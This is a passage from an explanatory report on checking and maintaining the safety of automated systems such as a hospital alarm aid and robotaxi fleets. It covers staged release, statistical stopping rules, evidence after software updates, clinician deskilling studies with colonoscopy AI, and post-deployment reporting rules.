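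**Redesigning the system.** Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard, a simpler component that checks the main one and is easier to verify. A guard for the alarm aid might call a doctor whenever a patient's blood oxygen stays below 85% for two minutes, whatever the risk score. The guard would add new hazards, such as false alarms when the clip slips off a finger, so the developer would have to repeat the hazard analysis and the joint test.

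A limited deployment reduces the harm from a mistaken approval, but may not reveal the mistake. A hospital that used the original aid for 10,000 cases a year would have 12 or 13 deaths a year among patients on the drug instead of 10, a difference that chance could easily explain. Across a hundred such hospitals, the aid would cause 250 extra deaths a year in that group. The developer should therefore pool the results from the first hospitals and check them by patient group before a wider launch.

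**Staying manual.** Morey and colleagues report that every aid they tested looked impressive on its own, which put organisations under considerable pressure to deploy it. The joint tests helped the organisations decide whether to accept, reject or invest more in the aid. Rejection is reasonable when the evidence is weak, but it can also do harm. If the revised alarm aid works as calculated, a hospital that refuses it will have about eight more deaths in every 10,000 cases than one that uses it. A reviewer who rejects a system should therefore specify what evidence would change the decision.

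### A checklist for the reviewer

| What to check | Sign of bad work |
|---|---|
| The developer fixed the comparator, outcome, margin and required confidence before seeing the data | The margin or main outcome changed after the first results |
| The manual baseline describes the people who do the job now, in the same places and with their usual equipment | The baseline is a national average, or comes from volunteers using unfamiliar software |
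| The whole confidence interval lies within the margin | The developer relies on "no significant difference" |
| Several methods, and people outside the company, contributed to the list of failure conditions | Every condition on the list involves a broken part |
| Each important condition has enough independent test cases | The report gives a huge total of miles or cases with no breakdown |
| The joint test includes wrong advice and a realistic workload | The report gives separate accuracy figures for the system and the staff |
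| Testers caused faults and timed the response until someone had the situation under control | The timing stops when a hand touches the controls |
| The risk sum weights mistakes by the harm they do | The report counts errors but not injuries or deaths |
| Uncertain frequencies come with a range or a break-even value | A single precise figure has no source |
| No recognisable group is worse off by more than the margin | The developer left out a group because it was "too small to analyse" |
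| The system or its operator can recognise the limits of approved use in time | The only safeguard is a warning in the manual |
| Each objection has an answer, or a named person has accepted the remaining risk | The safety case contains no objections |
| Someone independent has argued that the system is unsafe | Reviewers saw only the evidence that the developer selected |
| The decision considers narrower use, withheld advice, redesign and manual operation | The developer offered only full approval or rejection |

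## Keeping the claim true in service

A safety case describes one version of a system, used by particular people in particular conditions, and all of these change after approval. The supplier of the alarm aid retrains its model, the hospital opens a heart ward, and the nurses who worked without the aid retire. The original evidence may still be accurate about the operation it measured, but patients now depend on a different one. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists wear, software updates and changing patterns of use among the factors that affect a car once it is on the road, and describes safety assessment of cars in use as "not yet operational".

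### Releasing a system in stages

A developer can limit the harm from a mistaken approval by increasing exposure gradually and deciding in advance what evidence each increase requires. A plan for the alarm aid might look like this.

| Stage | Use | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The aid scores every patient on two wards, but nurses can't see the scores | Its error rates match the tests, both overall and for each group of patients |
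| Supervised use | Nurses on the two wards see the scores, and a doctor reviews every patient the aid rates as low risk | Nurses overrule bad advice at least as often as in the joint test |
| Limited use | Ten wards use the aid without the extra review | Harm stays within the limits of a stopping rule for a stated number of patients |
| General use | Other hospitals join a few at a time | The pooled results show no recognisable group worse off by more than the margin |

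Silent running is also the last chance to measure how well nurses work before the aid changes their habits.

Supervision makes a system look safer than it is, because the supervisor catches some of its mistakes. The developer should treat each correction as a possible failure and work out what would have happened without it, for example by replaying a safety driver's takeovers in simulation.

It also helps to expand in one way at a time. If a taxi company adds cars, night driving and a new city in the same month, it won't know which of them caused a rise in crashes. Fleet size can affect safety by itself. During San Francisco's power cut, for example, too many robotaxis requested remote help at once.

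### A stopping rule

During each stage, the company needs a rule for when to pause and when to expand. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where a new taxi fleet operates. Let *E* be the number of crashes people would have had over the fleet's mileage so far, and *N* the number the fleet has had. Under the Poisson distribution, a count of *N* is 2^*N* × *e*^(−*E*) times as likely if the cars are twice as dangerous as people as it is if they are equally safe. The company pauses the fleet when this ratio reaches 20. Taking logarithms gives the rule:

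pause when 0.693*N* − *E* ≥ 3

The rule for expanding compares cars that are half as dangerous as people with cars that are equally safe:

expand when 0.5*E* − 0.693*N* ≥ 3

| Miles driven | Crashes people would have had | Pause if the fleet has had | Expand if the fleet has had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 8 or more | Too early |
| 1 million | 4 | 11 or more | Too early |
| 1.5 million | 6 | 13 or more | 0 |
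| 2.5 million | 10 | 19 or more | 2 or fewer |
| 5 million | 20 | 34 or more | 10 or fewer |

The company can check these limits after every crash. If the cars are as safe as human drivers, the chance that the first rule ever pauses them is at most 5%. If they are at least as dangerous as human drivers, the chance that the second rule ever lets the company expand their use is also at most 5%.

An ordinary significance test doesn't have this property, because random variation can produce an extreme result each time the data are checked. An analyst who tests the running total each week at the usual 5% threshold has a roughly 30% chance of finding a "significant" difference during the first year, even if there is none. The correction requires stronger evidence at each look. An analyst who planned to look only once, after 2.5 million miles, could pause the fleet at 16 crashes instead of 19 and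 expand it at 4 instead of 2.

If the cars are twice as dangerous as people, the rule pauses them after a little over 2 million miles on average. By then they have had about 17 injury crashes, compared with the 8 or 9 human drivers would have had over the same distance. A fleet half as dangerous as people needs about 5 million miles on average before it can expand. A fleet exactly as safe as people will usually trigger neither rule, so the plan also needs a mileage at which the company stops waiting and reviews the evidence.

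If the human crash rate is uncertain, using the low end of its plausible range makes the company quicker to pause and slower to expand.

A long good record can make the rule for pausing almost useless. Suppose a fleet has had 20 crashes where people would have had 100, and a bad update then makes it twice as dangerous as people. If the count continues from the start, the fleet will have about 460 more crashes before the rule pauses it. The company should restart the count with each update. It could also reset the pause score to zero whenever it falls below zero, so that good driving never builds up credit against later crashes. The drawback is an occasional false alarm, because the 5% limit no longer covers the fleet's whole life.

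### How much evidence survives an update

After restarting the count, an analyst can still use the old evidence at a reduced weight, with the same Bayesian method that turns earlier evidence into imaginary driving. Suppose a fleet had 10 crashes before an update, where human drivers would have had 40, and has had 3 since the update, where they would have had 4.

| Weight given to the old record | Fleet's crashes | People's crashes | Estimated ratio | Probability that the fleet is more dangerous |
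|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 + 3 = 13 | 40 + 4 = 44 | 0.30 | Under 0.1% |
| One tenth | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0.50 | 4% |
| None | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 24% |

How much weight to give evidence from before an update depends on what the update changed. If it only redesigned the passengers' screen, nearly all the driving evidence should still apply. If the developer retrained the model that recognises pedestrians, the old record is weak evidence about how the system handles pedestrians but may still be good evidence about the brakes.

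This reasoning is hardest to apply to "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Engineers can't easily show that retraining such a model left a given part of its behaviour unchanged. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised concerns at the UN in October 2026 that it is hard to see how these systems reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find the causes of accidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a separate Japanese update, governments and industry nevertheless consider Regulation No. 185 generally applicable to these systems and don't want to treat them as a special case. Japan had collected views on retraining, among other topics.

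The developer should run every stored test on the new version and compare the results case by case. Suppose the old version failed 50 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 40. If the old version passed 25 of those 40, the update fixed 35 failures and introduced 25, and the developer should investigate each of the 25.

Crash data is slow to reveal problems that the tests miss. A company with Waymo's mileage and injury crash rate could compare the new version fairly with the old one by running each in half its cars on the same streets. It would still need about four months to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of injury crashes.

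Near misses are more frequent than crashes, so they can give an earlier warning. GlobalAutoRegs summarises research that the European Commission presented in October 2026. The research used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure of danger was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 83% for time to collision. But the recordings came from human drivers, and a computer that reacts faster might follow more closely without being less safe. A company should therefore check that a measure predicts crashes for its own cars before relying on it.

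### When the conditions change

A system can become unsafe without any change to its software. The original alarm aid reduced total deaths only where fewer than about 6% of patients took a heart-slowing drug. If a new heart ward raises the share from 2% to 8%, the same aid goes from preventing 5.6 deaths in every 10,000 cases to causing 2.4.

Pharmacy records show the share of patients on the drug every month, so the hospital can spot a change in that share without waiting for those deaths. A rise in deaths that small could take years to distinguish from chance. For every frequency in the risk sum, the developer should name a source that tracks it and a value at which someone must act.

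### When people lose skill

Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they no longer use has some support from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*), studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared examinations done without the software after its introduction with those from the three months before it arrived.

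Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, and other things changed besides the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers didn't have withdrawal times, which would have helped to test the second explanation because doctors inspect the bowel as they withdraw the instrument.

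In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) considers the missing times important and suspects that differences between the patients still affect the result. Zhou also notes that the doctors' overall detection rate of 25.7% was well below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring, although these were rare in both periods.

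A later trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
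|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but that doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside this interval, so a loss that large is unlikely in the Norwegian group, but a smaller one is possible. The inexperienced doctors had up to two years of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

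Other evidence is sparse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. In a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues, unaided detection didn't decline after doctors began using AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may simply have improved over such a long study.

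The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right, because the studies measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish study is the better guide for systems that help with only some of the work. The revised alarm aid is one of these, because it advises nurses about every patient except those on the drug. Its claim allows the nurses' unaided accuracy to fall only from 80% to 78%, so a much smaller loss than the Polish one could make the claim false.

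In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that it isn't necessarily harmful for doctors to practise one task less and shift their attention to others. They think it becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and they called for rigorous trials.

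Separate audits are worthwhile, but they need many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in nurses' accuracy from 80% to 77%, a hospital needs about 2,900 unaided decisions from before the aid is introduced and as many from afterwards. Most hospitals would have to pool their results, and none can collect the earlier set once the aid is in use.

### Which baseline to use

Loss of skill also distorts the comparison with manual operation. In the Polish centres, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, about 3 percentage points more than the same doctors found without AI in the same months, and about 3 points less than they had found before AI was introduced. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the figures illustrate how a trial could credit AI with an improvement after AI had weakened the skills of the control group's doctors. Budzyń and colleagues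 suggest that this may explain part of the benefit reported in earlier randomised trials. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the control group's doctors in each trial had already used AI.

The hospital can use the rate from before the AI to judge whether introducing it made patients safer, and the current unaided rate to estimate what would happen if it switched the AI off tomorrow. If the Polish figures were exact, introducing the AI would have been a mistake, but switching it off would make things worse until the doctors recovered their skills.

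Manual operation can also become safer, which makes an old baseline too lenient. In the figures Kalra and Paddock used, American road deaths per mile fell by 37% between 1994 and 2013. Better brakes, airbags and road design can contribute to such a fall. An automated car that was 10% safer than human drivers in 1994 and never changed would have been 43% more dangerous than them by 2013.

A developer should measure the manual baseline again every year or two, by the same method, and require the system to be at least as safe as the safer of the original and current baselines. The standard then rises if manual operation improves but doesn't fall if operators lose skill. The new measurement may mislead when automation has taken over much of the work. For example, if robotaxis carry most people home from bars, the remaining human drivers may look safer because fewer of them are drunk.

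### What the rules require after approval

The UN's rules on automated driving require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment, and require the vehicles to store safety data, according to UN News. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the January 2026 draft of the Global Technical Regulation, which parallels Regulation No. 185. The draft requires manufacturers to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences and to run an auditable safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life.

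Governments were already discussing gaps in these duties in October 2026, while Regulation No. 185 was still open to objections. GlobalAutoRegs lists amendments proposed by the European Commission, including recovery plans for failures that affect a whole fleet, indicators based on near misses, and explicit steps that lead from a finding in service to corrective action and a review of the approval. The last proposal suggests that the current text doesn't spell out when a finding should reopen an approval. Britain complained that the definition of a critical occurrence is logically inconsistent and that the rules don't cover reactivating a system after a fault clears.

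Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the transport secretary to assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year, including how far it is consistent with the statement of safety principles. As Mondaq explains, the Act also creates powers to monitor safety data and enforce compliance, and provides for independent investigations. A yearly assessment works for checking whether roads are becoming safer, but is much too slow to catch a bad software release. *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, proposes that manufacturers tell the regulator at once about any event that invalidates the safety case, and send other data periodically to reveal trends.

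American federal reporting covers only crashes. Under the order described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), companies have five days to report an automated vehicle's crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. Companies report some less serious crashes monthly, such as those where they expect more than $1,000 in damage. The order doesn't cover a car that drives into a closed work zone without hitting anything.

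California requires more, including quarterly reports of driverless vehicles that become immobilised (California DMV, 2026), which would cover cars stranded by a power cut. In the California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, companies are asked to classify the causes of system failures using categories such as construction, weather and loss of communication.

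### What should reopen the case

A company that reports only what the law requires may miss the events that matter most to its safety case. It should decide before release which events will make it re-examine that case.

| Event | Example | What to re-examine |
|---|---|---|
| A failure condition missing from the original list | The alarm aid misjudges patients on a new drug | The hazard analysis, and why it missed this condition |
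| A near miss that only luck kept harmless | A taxi passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing | How often this happens and how badly it could end |
| A failure that returns after a fix | Cars enter closed work zones again after an update | How the developer diagnoses problems and tests its fixes |
| A frequency outside its assumed range | A new ward doubles the share of patients on the drug | The risk sum |
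| A fallback that fails, or that people need more often than planned | Remote staff take five minutes to answer a stranded car | The fault tests and the staffing |
| A fall in unaided skill | Nurses' accuracy without advice drops to 77% | Every claim that relies on people taking over |
| A change in the manual baseline | Most new cars now have better emergency braking | The comparison with human drivers |

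After a near miss, the developer should estimate the harm it could have caused from the circumstances, such as the car's speed and how close the workers were. Companies often point out that nobody was hurt, but this is weak reassurance, even after a dozen harmless entries into closed work zones. If each entry had a 22% chance of injuring someone, there would still be a 5% chance of a dozen in a row without an injury.

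The system can sometimes stay in service while the case is reopened. If the problem is confined to a condition that the operator can recognise in time, the operator can exclude that condition while the developer investigates. If nobody yet knows what triggers the failure, excluding conditions may not prevent the next one, so the company should pause the service or bring back supervision until it has an explanation.
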